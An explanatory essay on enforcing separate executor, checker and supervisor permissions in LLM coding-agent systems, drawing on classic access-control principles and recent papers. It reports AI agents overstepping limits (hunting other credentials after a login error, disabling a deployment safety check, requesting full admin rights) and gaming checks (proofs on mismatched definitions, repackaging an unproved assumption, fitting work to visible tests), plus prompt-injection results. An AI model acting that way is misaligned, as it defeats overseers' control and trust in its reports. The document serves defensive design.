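# Separating executor, checker and supervisor roles in LLM agent systems: who may start agents, who may write files, and how the limits are enforced

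## Agents, roles and the security principles behind them

A multi-agent coding system puts several language-model agents to work on one software project. Usually one agent changes the code, another checks the change, and a third assigns the work and acts on the result. An agent's title is only a line in its instructions, which models don't always follow. Enforcing a role therefore requires a program that refuses forbidden actions whatever text the model produces. The designer must decide who may start further agents, who may change which files, and where to enforce these limits. Most of the ideas for this come from computer-security research of the 1970s and 1980s on how people and programs with no reason to trust each other could share one machine.

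### How a coding agent acts

A language model only takes in and produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, has to open files and run programs for it. At each turn the harness sends the model the user's request, the available actions and the results of all earlier actions. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action in a fixed format, such as replacing some lines in a named file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. An agent is a model run in this loop.

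Some tool calls can do far more than others. A file edit names one file, so the harness can check the name against a list before making the edit. A shell command is a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter, which can start almost any program on the machine, and that program can write files, use the network or start more programs. One tool call may therefore lead to thousands of actions that the harness never inspects individually. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, treats the two kinds of call differently. In the mode described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead at once, while shell commands not already allowed by a standing rule go to a second model, a classifier that can block them. Requests to start another agent also go to the classifier.

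Starting an agent is a tool call. The parent model writes an instruction, and the harness opens a new loop with that instruction in place of the user's request. The new agent's final answer returns to the parent as the result of the call.

The operating system runs every program under an account and uses that account to decide which files the program may open. When one program starts another, the new program inherits the account, unless someone has arranged otherwise. A harness that a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's account. A second agent started by that harness normally does too, whether it is another loop inside the harness or a separate program. The operating system therefore cannot distinguish an agent told to change code from one told to check it. Either agent can write any file the other can, even if its instructions forbid it. Separate accounts or a sandbox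 (an operating-system boundary around what a program can reach) would change this, but someone has to set them up.

### One change, three roles

Suppose a user reports that an invoicing program prints the wrong due date on invoices issued on 31 January, and asks for a fix. The supervisor, the agent or program that divides the work, starts an executor and tells it to repair the fault on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. The executor reads the date code, edits one function, adds a test, runs the tests through the shell and reports back. The supervisor then starts a checker, which may be an agent or an ordinary test program, and gives it the original request and the branch. The checker runs the tests, reads the change and records a verdict. If it rejects the change, the supervisor sends the reasons to the executor, which tries again. If it accepts,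 the supervisor merges the branch into the main version, which everyone uses.

These jobs need different rights. The executor needs write permission (the right to create, change or delete files in a stated set of paths) for the source code. The checker needs to read everything and write only its verdict. The supervisor needs the right to merge and a spawn right, which is permission to start other agents, possibly limited by role, number or depth. It has no obvious reason to edit code. If the executor can also write the verdict, the merge depends on the executor alone and the checker adds nothing.

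### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the classic way of writing such rights down. His matrix has a row for each domain, meaning a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the kinds of access that the domain has to the object. Three columns of his own example, without the marks for copying rights, look like this:

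| | File 1 | File 2 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | owner, read, write | | |
| Domain 2 | read | write | wakeup |
| Domain 3 | read | owner | |

Domain 1 owns file 1 and has let the other two domains read it. Only domain 2 may wake process 1, a running program. An empty cell means no access. The table records rights over processes in the same way as rights over files, so it can hold both write permissions and spawn rights. A permission matrix for agents is the same kind of table, with a row for each role and a column for each class of paths or each role it might start. The copying marks show which rights a domain may pass on. Lampson noted that without them, nothing stops a subordinate program with bugs from giving access away. For agents, the rule of attenuation addresses the same concern by requiring that a new agent's rights never exceed its parent's.

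An access matrix works only if the enforcing program knows whose row to look up. Lampson illustrated this with an idealised system in which programs only exchange messages. If a program named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, so the sender cannot forge it. Two agents running under one account in effect share the same first number, so the enforcing program cannot tell them apart.

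An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or indirectly, and this can be far more than its row in the access matrix shows. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X by any means. Checking O'Hara's own entry isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change that entry, or change who may change it, and so on upwards. For agents, the same search has to cover shell commands, configuration files and other agents.

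### Least privilege and the two keys

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a closer look. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. For example, an executor that repairs a date function doesn't need the password to the live customer database, and without it the executor can't easily damage the database.

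In practice, users often give agents broader permissions than this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands by June. In the same count, 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect.

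Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, designers start from no access and list what to permit. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in. The principle makes mistakes easier to notice. Somebody complains when a missing permission blocks a legitimate action, but a missing prohibition lets a forbidden action succeed, and nobody may notice for a long time. Claude Code relies on a list of prohibitions when it enters auto mode. It sets aside users' rules that would let arbitrary code run, and Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

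Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which a shared account removes. Two kinds of control can check what agents do. A request check inspects one tool call and admits it, refuses it or refers it to someone. It is often implemented as a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as just before a tool call. A resource boundary, such as a sandbox, limits what any admitted program can reach. A request check on a shell command examines the text of the command but not each file that the resulting program opens, so by itself it doesn't provide complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

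They also recommended locks that need two keys, a principle they called separation of privilege. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

Separation of duties means that no single party can complete a sensitive action alone. Accountants had long applied this idea to whole procedures, and in April 1987 David Clark of M.I.T. and David Wilson of Ernst & Whinney applied it to computer security. They argued that earlier work had served the defence establishment's interest in secrecy and neglected integrity, the correctness of the data, which mattered more in commerce. NIST, the US standards institute, sums up their policy in its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and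 an audit trail. Well-formed transactions are changes made only through programs that keep the records consistent.

The standard illustration is a clerk who sometimes prepares payment vouchers and sometimes issues cheques, but may never issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared. A plain access matrix can't express this condition, because the clerk's row would show both rights and the restriction depends on who prepared the particular voucher. A system that lets one agent execute and check at different times has the same problem. It must either record which agent did what or give each agent a fixed role.

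### The confused deputy

Even when rights are separated, a party can misuse the rights of a helper that has more of them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company let its compiler, the program that translates source code, write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

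Hardy found that the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. The compiler then ran with authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* retell the story with the statistics file as the one overwritten, and point out that the user alone could not have written to it. Tymshare tried a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

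In the invoice example, the supervisor is the agent most likely to become a confused deputy. It holds the right to merge, and if it merges whatever branch the executor's report names, it uses its own authority to carry out the executor's choice. Authority also becomes unclear when a parent agent passes instructions down to a new one. The new agent receives the parent's instruction as the user's message, so, as Anthropic points out, every task in it looks fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when the parent delegates, while it can still distinguish what the user asked for from what the parent came up with.

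### Three reasons for limits

Lampson gave two reasons for protection, malice and error, and observed that both apply to programs as much as to people. Agents also create a need for protection in a case that involves neither malice nor error.

Errors are the most ordinary problem. An agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Least privilege is the main defense because it limits the damage even if nobody predicted the mistake, and fail-safe defaults protect objects nobody thought to write rules for. Neither helps with mistakes an agent makes within its proper rights. The executor must be able to write the date code, so it can also write it incorrectly, and a separate checker has to catch those errors.

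In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The independent developer Simon Willison worries about this more than about accidental damage. It closely resembles Hardy's story, since the agent holds the user's authority and a stranger supplies the instructions. Success rates vary widely. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review of its actions and 19.03% against the same model with full access. The ranking may not hold, because Anthropic sponsored the test and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. Still, a success rate of one in twenty is enough for an attacker who can plant many pages.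 Least privilege limits what a hijacked agent can do. Separation of duties forces the attacker to hijack a second agent too, but this helps little if the checker reads the same planted text.

The remaining case is overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. Anthropic reports an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another that retried a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. When asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Complete mediation matters most here, because an agent that finds one route blocked may try another, and a rule that covers only the obvious route will not stop it. For the same reason, least privilege has to extend to stray credentials. Separation of duties prevents the agent from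 approving its own shortcut.

People asked to approve each action often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% caught it. Among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, but real users approve 97% of prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic found that it let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of those misses, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Credentials that don't allow the agent to overwrite history would prevent this regardless of how the classifier interprets the request.

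## Choosing which roles to separate

It is safer to start from the decisions in the task than from the titles executor, checker and supervisor, because starting from the titles can easily produce three agents with the same rights. The designer first looks for pairs of decisions that must not belong to the same party, and only then assigns each decision to an agent, an ordinary program or a person.

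Repairing the invoice date involves at least six decisions:

- what counts as a correct due date
- what code to write
- which commands to run, and with whose rights
- whether the finished change is acceptable
- whether to try again, and with how many agents
- whether to merge

Two tasks need different owners if a single owner could, by making a mistake or following planted instructions, do damage before anyone else has a chance to stop it. One agent can both choose which function to edit and edit it, because the checker will see a wrong choice in the change. Writing a change and merging it need different owners, because otherwise a mistake could reach the main version before anyone else checks it. A second owner counts only if the first cannot write the second's verdict or alter its rules, so two agents under one account with no sandbox between them do not qualify.

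### Four pairs worth checking

The rule about the clerk and his vouchers separates proposing from approving. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) puts approval in a program outside the model. That program allows an action, refuses it or refers it to a human, and a second program carries out only what the first has approved. Testing showed that in early versions an approval covered only the description of an action, so the file could change before it ran, and that the same approval could be used twice. Jing now ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets it be used only once.

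This separation also fails if the approver is controlled by the proposer. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. An executor that starts and instructs its own checker can do this. Jing did not test collusion between agents, so the warning is based on argument rather than measurement, but following it takes little effort.

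Writing and running are harder to separate, since an executor that can't run its own tests is of little use. Only the run whose result everybody relies on has to be separate. Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes Trellis, a system whose agents translate mathematical papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The worker, which writes the proofs, can have a build server test its edits any number of times. Later the supervisor, which is an ordinary program, requests the official build from the same server. For both kinds of build, the server copies the worker's files into the supervisor's own workspace and compiles them there, so the worker gets accurate feedback but can't tamper with the build. In the invoice example, the tests that decide the merge should also run somewhere the executor can't alter. Those tests run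 code that the executor wrote, so the machine they run on shouldn't hold credentials the executor lacks. Otherwise the executor could use them through its code, much as Tymshare's user reached the billing file through the compiler.

An agent that both does the work and defines success can finish the wrong task. In Pegden's early experiments, agents often produced Lean proofs that passed every check but rested on a definition that didn't match the paper, and one such definition could undermine all the target theorems. Trellis therefore settles the statements before proof work begins. For a paper by the mathematician Domagoj Bradač, the finished formalization had 156 entries, but the meaning of the five target theorems depended on only four definitions. A person has to approve just the targets and those definitions, which are few enough to check properly, and must approve them again if a later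 edit changes their meaning. The executor in the invoice example may add tests, but someone else should supply the test for 31 January that decides the merge. Read access to the scoring code also matters, because agents that have it may fit their work to the test cases.

A party that both starts agents and judges them may see only their reports. Some of Pegden's simpler pipelines failed this way. A worker kept telling a reviewing agent that it had reduced the problem to something else, and in one experiment it renamed and repackaged the same unproved assumption for about 150 rounds. So a judge should look at the work itself, or at a program's measurement of it, and the party that starts agents shouldn't be able to enter a verdict on their behalf.

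### Three divisions in use

In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this last rule in EvoTrias, a system for program evolution. Such systems write candidate programs, score them, and build further candidates on the better ones. Ai and colleagues identify three decisions in that loop: *govern* (direct the search), *propose* (write the next candidate) and *judge* (settle whether a candidate is valid and how well it scores).

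In EvoTrias, a governance program picks an earlier candidate to build on, some others for inspiration, and any notes worth passing along. A coding agent receives this package, writes one candidate, submits it and stops. A private evaluator returns only validity, a score and some summary metrics. The call that records an attempt reads the score from the evaluator's result file and has no field for entering one, so no number that an agent reports can enter the search.

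The user's coding session acts as orchestrator. It queries the governance program for the number of tasks to start and starts that many agents, but never handles their candidates. Hooks give each new agent a task identity from a limited pool. If the orchestrator starts too many agents, the extra ones get no identity, so the task budget is not exceeded. Other hooks deny access to the evaluator's source and to results from tasks that the governance program didn't select.

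Trellis divides the supervisor's job differently. A model called the reviewer chooses what the worker should do next and which entries it may edit. A deterministic program, the kernel, rejects any choice outside its rules. After the worker's edit, the kernel checks the form of the files, has them built, and looks for unproved steps. Separate model verifiers start only after these checks, and they judge whether the mathematics means what it should. The worker is the only agent that can write to the project files, and only the supervisor program can write to the version history.

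Jing's design has four parts: a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The planner drafts actions, and the executor is a program that carries out the approved ones, so the planner is the closest match to an agent that does the work.

| System | Executor | Checker | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing's design | Planner drafts actions; a privileged program carries them out | Policy gate before each action; auditor reviews the log later | No separate one; a human answers referred requests |
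| EvoTrias | Coding agent that writes one candidate | Private evaluator program | Governance program directs the search; a model session starts agents |
| Trellis | Worker | Build server, model verifiers and a human | Kernel sets limits; a model reviewer chooses within them |

Jing's gate checks actions, while the checkers in EvoTrias and Trellis mainly judge finished work. A coding agent with access to anything valuable needs both kinds of check, which can have different owners. An action gate could approve every edit in a repair that still prints the wrong date. A checker that sees only the finished branch could approve a correct repair and miss that the agent damaged a shared database while making it.

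Separate roles can use the same model. In the run on Bradač's paper, GPT-5.5 served as worker, reviewer and every verifier, with different rights and instructions in each role. The run formalized all five theorems in 140 cycles over roughly two days, which is good evidence that the division can work. But Pegden's comparison with simpler pipelines is informal, so we can't tell from this run how much of the success came from the division.

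### Code or a model in each role

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) divides the steps of a workflow between code and a model. Looping, branching, sequencing and error handling belong in code because they have to happen exactly as specified. Understanding language, summarising, generating code and making judgement calls need a model because they have no single specified output. On this view, a model that controls the loop will sometimes skip a step or stop early, however capable it is, because sampling text can't guarantee exact repetition.

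That is a reason to write the supervisor as ordinary code wherever recorded facts determine its next step. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, measured the effect of this choice on translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. They compared a fixed program with a model in deciding the order of steps, the retries and when to stop, and kept the models, prompts, tools and source programs the same.

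Across three models, the translated programs matched the original outputs on 96.1% to 96.9% of tests under fixed control and 95.8% to 96.4% under model control. Fixed control also did slightly better in the worst runs and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. But model control produced more translations that passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, perhaps because a model that chooses its own repairs can fix a few difficult cases. So the main reasons to use code for control here are lower token use and predictability, and someone who cares most about complete passes could reasonably choose the model. The task also suited fixed control unusually well because its stages were known and its tests already existed. A supervisor that must divide a vague request into parts needs a model for that step, but code can still count the agents, enforce the retry limit and perform the merge.

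The checker's work should be divided in the same way, with code deciding whether the tests pass, whether the project builds and whether an action falls within written rules. Jing gave three commercial models the same safety instruction and ran each case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Depending on the model, the repeated answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, and the models let most bypass attempts through. The models' decisions cost $0.22 on average, while the coded gate used no tokens and always gives the same answer for a given action and policy.

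Limits enforced in code can also block legitimate work. Jing's deployed system blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had refused none of them, but its list of permitted locations included some where the sandbox did not allow writing. Anyone who divides enforcement between owners has to keep their rules consistent.

A model or a person has to judge whether a change does what the user meant, or whether a Lean statement expresses the theorem in a paper, because no fixed rule can. Trellis applies fixed rules to a model's verdict once it has been given. The kernel stores each verdict with a fingerprint of the material that the verifier judged, and reopens the question if that material changes. It also prevents the reviewer from sending the worker to prove a statement that hasn't passed verification. Pegden trusts the agents only to make progress. The correctness of a completed formalization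 depends on the build, the check for unproved assumptions and the human's approval of the target statements.

### What happened when EvoTrias merged two roles

Ai and colleagues ran a rare direct test of which component should make a decision. In one setting, the governance program chose which earlier candidates to build on, which lessons to share and when to change direction. In the other, the coding agent that wrote each candidate made those choices, with the full history available. Both settings used Claude Code with the model GLM-5.2, the same construction instructions, the same private evaluator and a budget of 50 tasks. Each setting ran three times on each of two problems: circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest possible total radius, and signal processing, where the goal is to write a program that filters noise out of signals.

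| | Separate governance | Coding agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, mean score | 2.6340 | 2.6253 |
| Signal processing, mean score | 0.760 | 0.639 |
| Tokens per run, circle packing | 25.9 million | 33.2 million |
| Tokens per run, signal processing | 27.6 million | 32.8 million |

Merging the roles used 19% to 28% more tokens, largely because each agent reread a history that kept growing. By the end of a run, a task used 1.70 to 1.86 times as many tokens as near the start, compared with 1.13 to 1.20 times when a separate program handled governance. All runs began with four different approaches, but on signal processing the merged agent soon narrowed its search to the one with the best early score in every run. The separate program kept all four going. The merged agent also wrote many more shared notes, about 90% of them from attempts that had barely changed the score.

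The circle-packing difference is weak evidence, because the scores are close to the best known for that problem and varied by more than the gap between the settings. The signal-processing gap of 0.121 looks real, though three runs is a small sample. In the main experiments, EvoTrias with the same model scored 0.733 on signal processing, so two sets of three runs differed by 0.027 with no change of owner. The people who built the system also designed and ran the comparison.

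The result is also hard to interpret because the governance program had a carefully designed search method, while the merged agent's instructions left the strategy open. When Ai and colleagues kept separate governance but started from one approach instead of four, the signal-processing score fell to 0.676. Much of the advantage may therefore come from maintaining several approaches. An agent that held both roles but was required to maintain several approaches might close part of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. I think the result supports moving long-run search decisions into a good program, but gives much weaker support for splitting roles in general. It also provides little evidence about security, because both settings kept the evaluator private.

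### When one agent is enough

Every handoff can lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this precise. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a divided system pass on. If M is computed from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who sees only the messages can't do better than the best possible reader of the full context.

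Tran and Kiela then compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each system the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0% correct, slightly more than the 38.0% for the strongest multi-agent design, in which two agents debated.

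The inequality applies to an ideal reader, and real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela accept that a divided system can perform better when a model uses its context badly enough. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) state that splitting helps when a fresh context prevents more errors than the handoff introduces. Long searches through large projects may meet this condition. Ai and colleagues tested an agent on OR-Tools, an optimisation library of about 680,000 lines. When the agent refined its own patch for 50 rounds, it gained 4.6% over the original solver. The same agent gained 13.2% when it worked inside EvoTrias.

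These results are about the quality of the work, whereas a separate approver is there for safety and can be worth having even if it never improves an answer. The approver needn't be another agent. For the invoice repair, a single agent could work in a sandbox that holds a copy of the source code, with no production credentials and no right to change the main version. An ordinary test program would run acceptance tests that the agent can't edit, and a person would read the change and merge it.

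Adding an LLM checker to that arrangement makes sense if people can't read all the changes, or if the tests miss faults that a reader would catch. The checker adds expense but no benefit if it reads only the executor's report, if it repeats a test that code has already run, or if the executor can overwrite its verdict. An extra executor is justified only if it improves the quality or speed of the work, because each new agent that inherits its parent's rights is one more that could misuse them through an error or a planted instruction.

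## Writing the permission matrix

Once each decision has an owner, someone has to write the result down in a form that a program can enforce. For the invoicing program, five classes of files are enough:

- **plan**: the task description and the list of steps
- **source**: the program's code, including any unit tests the executor writes for its own use
- **tests**: the acceptance tests that decide whether a change may be merged, and the settings of the program that runs them
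- **reports**: the checker's verdicts and reasons
- **rules**: agent definitions, hooks, settings and the matrix itself

| Role | Write plan | Write source | Write tests | Write reports | Write rules | Start supervisor | Start executor | Start checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | yes | | | | | | yes | yes |
| Executor | | yes | | | | | | |
| Checker | | | | yes | | | | |

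An empty cell means no permission, so the matrix grants 3 of 15 possible write permissions and 2 of 9 possible spawn permissions. Only a human may write tests and rules. Writing includes creating, renaming and deleting files.

### Reasons for each cell

The supervisor divides the work, so it writes the plan. An executor with write access to the plan could redefine the task as whatever it had finished, and a checker with the same access could drop a requirement it found hard to judge.

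Only the executor may write source code. The supervisor requests merges, so if it could also write code, it could request a merge of its own changes. A checker that edited the code would be judging its own edits.

No agent may write tests. The executor could loosen the test for 31 January until the wrong date passed, and a supervisor running out of retries could do the same. The choice is less obvious for the checker, which could usefully add tests for untested cases it notices. But the same permission would let it delete tests, and a mistake or a planted instruction would then lower the standard for every later change. So the checker describes the missing test in its report, and a human decides whether to add it. A team that adds tests many times a day might prefer a separate folder where the checker can create files but not change existing ones.

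Only the checker may write reports. The executor doesn't need a report file, since its final answer goes back to the supervisor. If the supervisor could write reports, it could record an acceptance that no checker gave.

The supervisor needs to start executors and checkers, but not another supervisor, which would have its own right to start agents and keep its own count of them. An executor that could start checkers would choose and instruct the agents that check its work. If it could start other executors, it could spread its task over agents that the supervisor hadn't counted. A checker that started an executor would influence the work it checks, and one that started more checkers could keep asking until one agreed. Either an executor or a checker could gain access to the plan and the merge by starting a supervisor.

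The table leaves out reading and merging. All three roles may read the plan, the source and the reports, but it is better to hide the acceptance tests from the executor. An ordinary program merges a branch at the supervisor's request, but only if the checker has accepted the exact version being merged and the branch does not change any tests or rules.

Some existing systems divide permissions in similar ways. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes roles in OpenCode that consist only of permission rules. OpenCode's planning role can edit only plan files, its exploring role can only read, and by default, agents started by another agent can't start more. In the design described in *ATM* (2026), reviewers and validators inspect drafts and run checks but don't have permission to write files.

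### The matrix as a configuration file

In neutral pseudocode, with two stars standing for everything below a folder, the matrix looks like this:

```
if no rule matches: refuse

class plan    = /plan/**
class source  = /src/**
class tests   = /acceptance/**, /test-runner.conf
class reports = /reports/**
class rules   = /agents/**, /hooks/**, /settings/**, /matrix.conf

role supervisor
    allow write plan
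    allow start executor, checker

role executor
    allow write source

role checker
    allow write reports

every role
    forbid write tests, rules
```

The first line is the default deny. If someone adds a deployment script and forgets to put it in a class, no agent can change it. The last line has no effect today, because no role has permission to write tests or rules. If someone later adds an overly broad permission, such as letting the executor write anywhere in the project, tests and rules will still be protected because the harness checks prohibitions first.

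*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents usually start from the opposite default, because they inherit the user's access. Restricting them afterwards requires a list of prohibitions, which is hard to complete. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes five weeks of revisions to one such list, although it only had to protect two paths.

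Some harnesses prompt the user when no rule matches, which works only if someone is there to answer. Gemini CLI, the coding agent described in Google's *Policy engine*, treats "ask" as "deny" when it runs unattended. A supervisor that runs overnight needs the same behaviour.

Mistakes in path patterns are easy to miss because the settings file looks right. In Claude Code, a pattern that begins with a single slash starts from a folder tied to the settings file, not from the root of the disk. A developer who puts a rule for `/secrets/**` in personal settings therefore protects a folder inside the settings directory and leaves the project's secrets folder open. Claude Code also accepts rules that name the Write tool and a path, but Anthropic's documentation says it never matches edits against them, so the user has to write an Edit rule instead. Before relying on a prohibition, someone should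 test it by attempting an action it is meant to block.

Permission rules also have to account for symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. Claude Code applies an allow rule only if both the link's path and its target's path match, but it applies a deny rule if either matches. A link in the source folder that points to the acceptance tests therefore gives the executor no access to them.

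A harness can catch some mistakes before any agent runs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns each agent to one permission tier, and the installer rejects an agent whose tools don't fit its tier. Agents in one tier may write only in declared paths, but the path check skips tiers with more privileges, including the coding tier. Under that design, this matrix's executor could write outside the source folder.

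### Limits on tool arguments

Each yes in the matrix is a condition on the arguments of a tool call. "Executor writes source" means that the harness accepts a file edit if its path argument lies in the source folder. "Supervisor starts checker" means that it accepts a request for a new agent if the role argument is "checker". Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a policy language from conditions of this kind. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it under stated conditions, and can specify what happens when it blocks a call. The executor's row might become:

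```
forbid edit_file  when path in tests or path in rules
allow  edit_file  when path in source
allow  run_tests  when suite == "unit"
```

Progent collects the rules for the requested tool and checks the forbid rules first. It allows a call exactly when no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule does. The executor has no rule for starting agents, so Progent would block any attempt to start one.

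By default, a blocked agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps the agent continue legitimate work, but it is poor advice if another tool can reach the same file. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends that the message for a firm prohibition state who or what refused the action and forbid workarounds. The paper leaves open whether models obey such messages.

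Limits on a tool's arguments work best when each argument has a narrow meaning, such as a path or a role. The text of a shell command is not that narrow, so shell access needs a sandbox.

Progent can also change its policy during a task. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update needs approval. A solver makes the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The same comparison would also help people who edit a matrix by hand, because it would flag every new version that allows something the old one didn't.

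Shi and colleagues tested Progent against planted instructions on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the corresponding rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent achieved this even though a language model wrote the policies, with every expansion approved automatically. On AgentDojo, a policy written at the start and never updated cut the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

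This is good evidence for argument limits, but weaker evidence for a role matrix. The AgentDojo tasks involved banking, travel, Slack and office work, and the agents mostly ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The multi-agent test put a coordinator and six specialists under one shared policy, so it didn't measure what separate rights add. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee is only as good as the policies people write for it. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls. For example, the executor could follow a planted instruction to miscalculate the due date using only its right to write source files.

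### When personal, project and organisation rules disagree

The rules for one session rarely come from one person. For example, an organisation might let agents edit all source code while one developer forbids edits to the payments folder. Claude Code reads settings from four files and can also receive them from an organisation's console. Anthropic explains that a setting's location determines which people and projects it affects.

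In Claude Code, the developer's prohibition stands. The program checks deny rules from every level first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a more precise allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If someone writes default deny as an explicit rule that forbids all writing and then adds the three permissions, no agent can write anything. Default deny therefore has to be what happens when no rule matches.

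Gemini CLI could give the opposite answer, because the rule with the highest rank wins there, whatever its effect. The rank is

tier + priority / 1000,

where the tier is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 3 for the project, 4 for the user and 5 for the administrator. An organisation's allow rule with priority 20 has rank 5.020 and beats a developer's deny rule with priority 900, which has rank 4.900. So administrators can guarantee that an action stays available, but users can't tighten what the administrator has allowed.

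Saved approvals enter the same ranking. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes an engine with this formula in which an approval saved for all future sessions becomes an allow rule at rank 4.950. That rule outranks any prohibition the same user wrote with a priority below 950, so permission to answer prompts includes permission to change the policy.

Progent also applies layered policies in order of priority, and a lower layer decides only when no rule above it matches. Under this algorithm, a call that the top policy forbids stays forbidden, but a lower policy can allow a call that the top one doesn't mention. This guarantee is weaker than the one Shi and colleagues claim, which is that the combined policy never allows more than the top one.

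YoloFS, the file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), applies the rule with the most specific path. A user can make a whole project read-only and still allow writes to one folder inside it. This is convenient when one person writes all the rules, but when several people write them, anyone who can add a narrow rule can override a broad prohibition.

The safest rule for this matrix is that any prohibition overrides conflicting permissions. As with fail-safe defaults, the reason is that people notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong permission. The drawback is that an exception requires rewriting the prohibition.

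Joshi argues that the harness should follow the same order, checking prohibitions before it consults the permission mode, a hook, an automatic checker or the user. Any of these can approve a call, and if that approval ends the check, the harness never reaches the prohibition. Joshi lists the resulting failures, such as a hook's approval overriding a deny rule or an old "always allow" overriding a newer prohibition. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, turned out to break this rule, so writing the rule down is not enough to ensure that a harness follows it.

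In a documented exception to Claude Code's rule order, an installed extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has organisation-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Without either protection, installing a mod is effectively the same as editing the rules.

A repository's own files need stricter treatment, because a stranger may have written them. If the harness gives all rules equal weight, a settings file in a downloaded project can grant the agent whatever rights its author chose. Under Joshi's solution, project files may widen permissions only after the user has explicitly trusted the folder. This restriction has to cover allow rules, extra directories, a looser default mode and sandbox settings. Claude Code lists the permissions a folder would grant before the user accepts them, but applies the folder's prohibitions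 immediately. In Gemini CLI, project rules currently have no effect.

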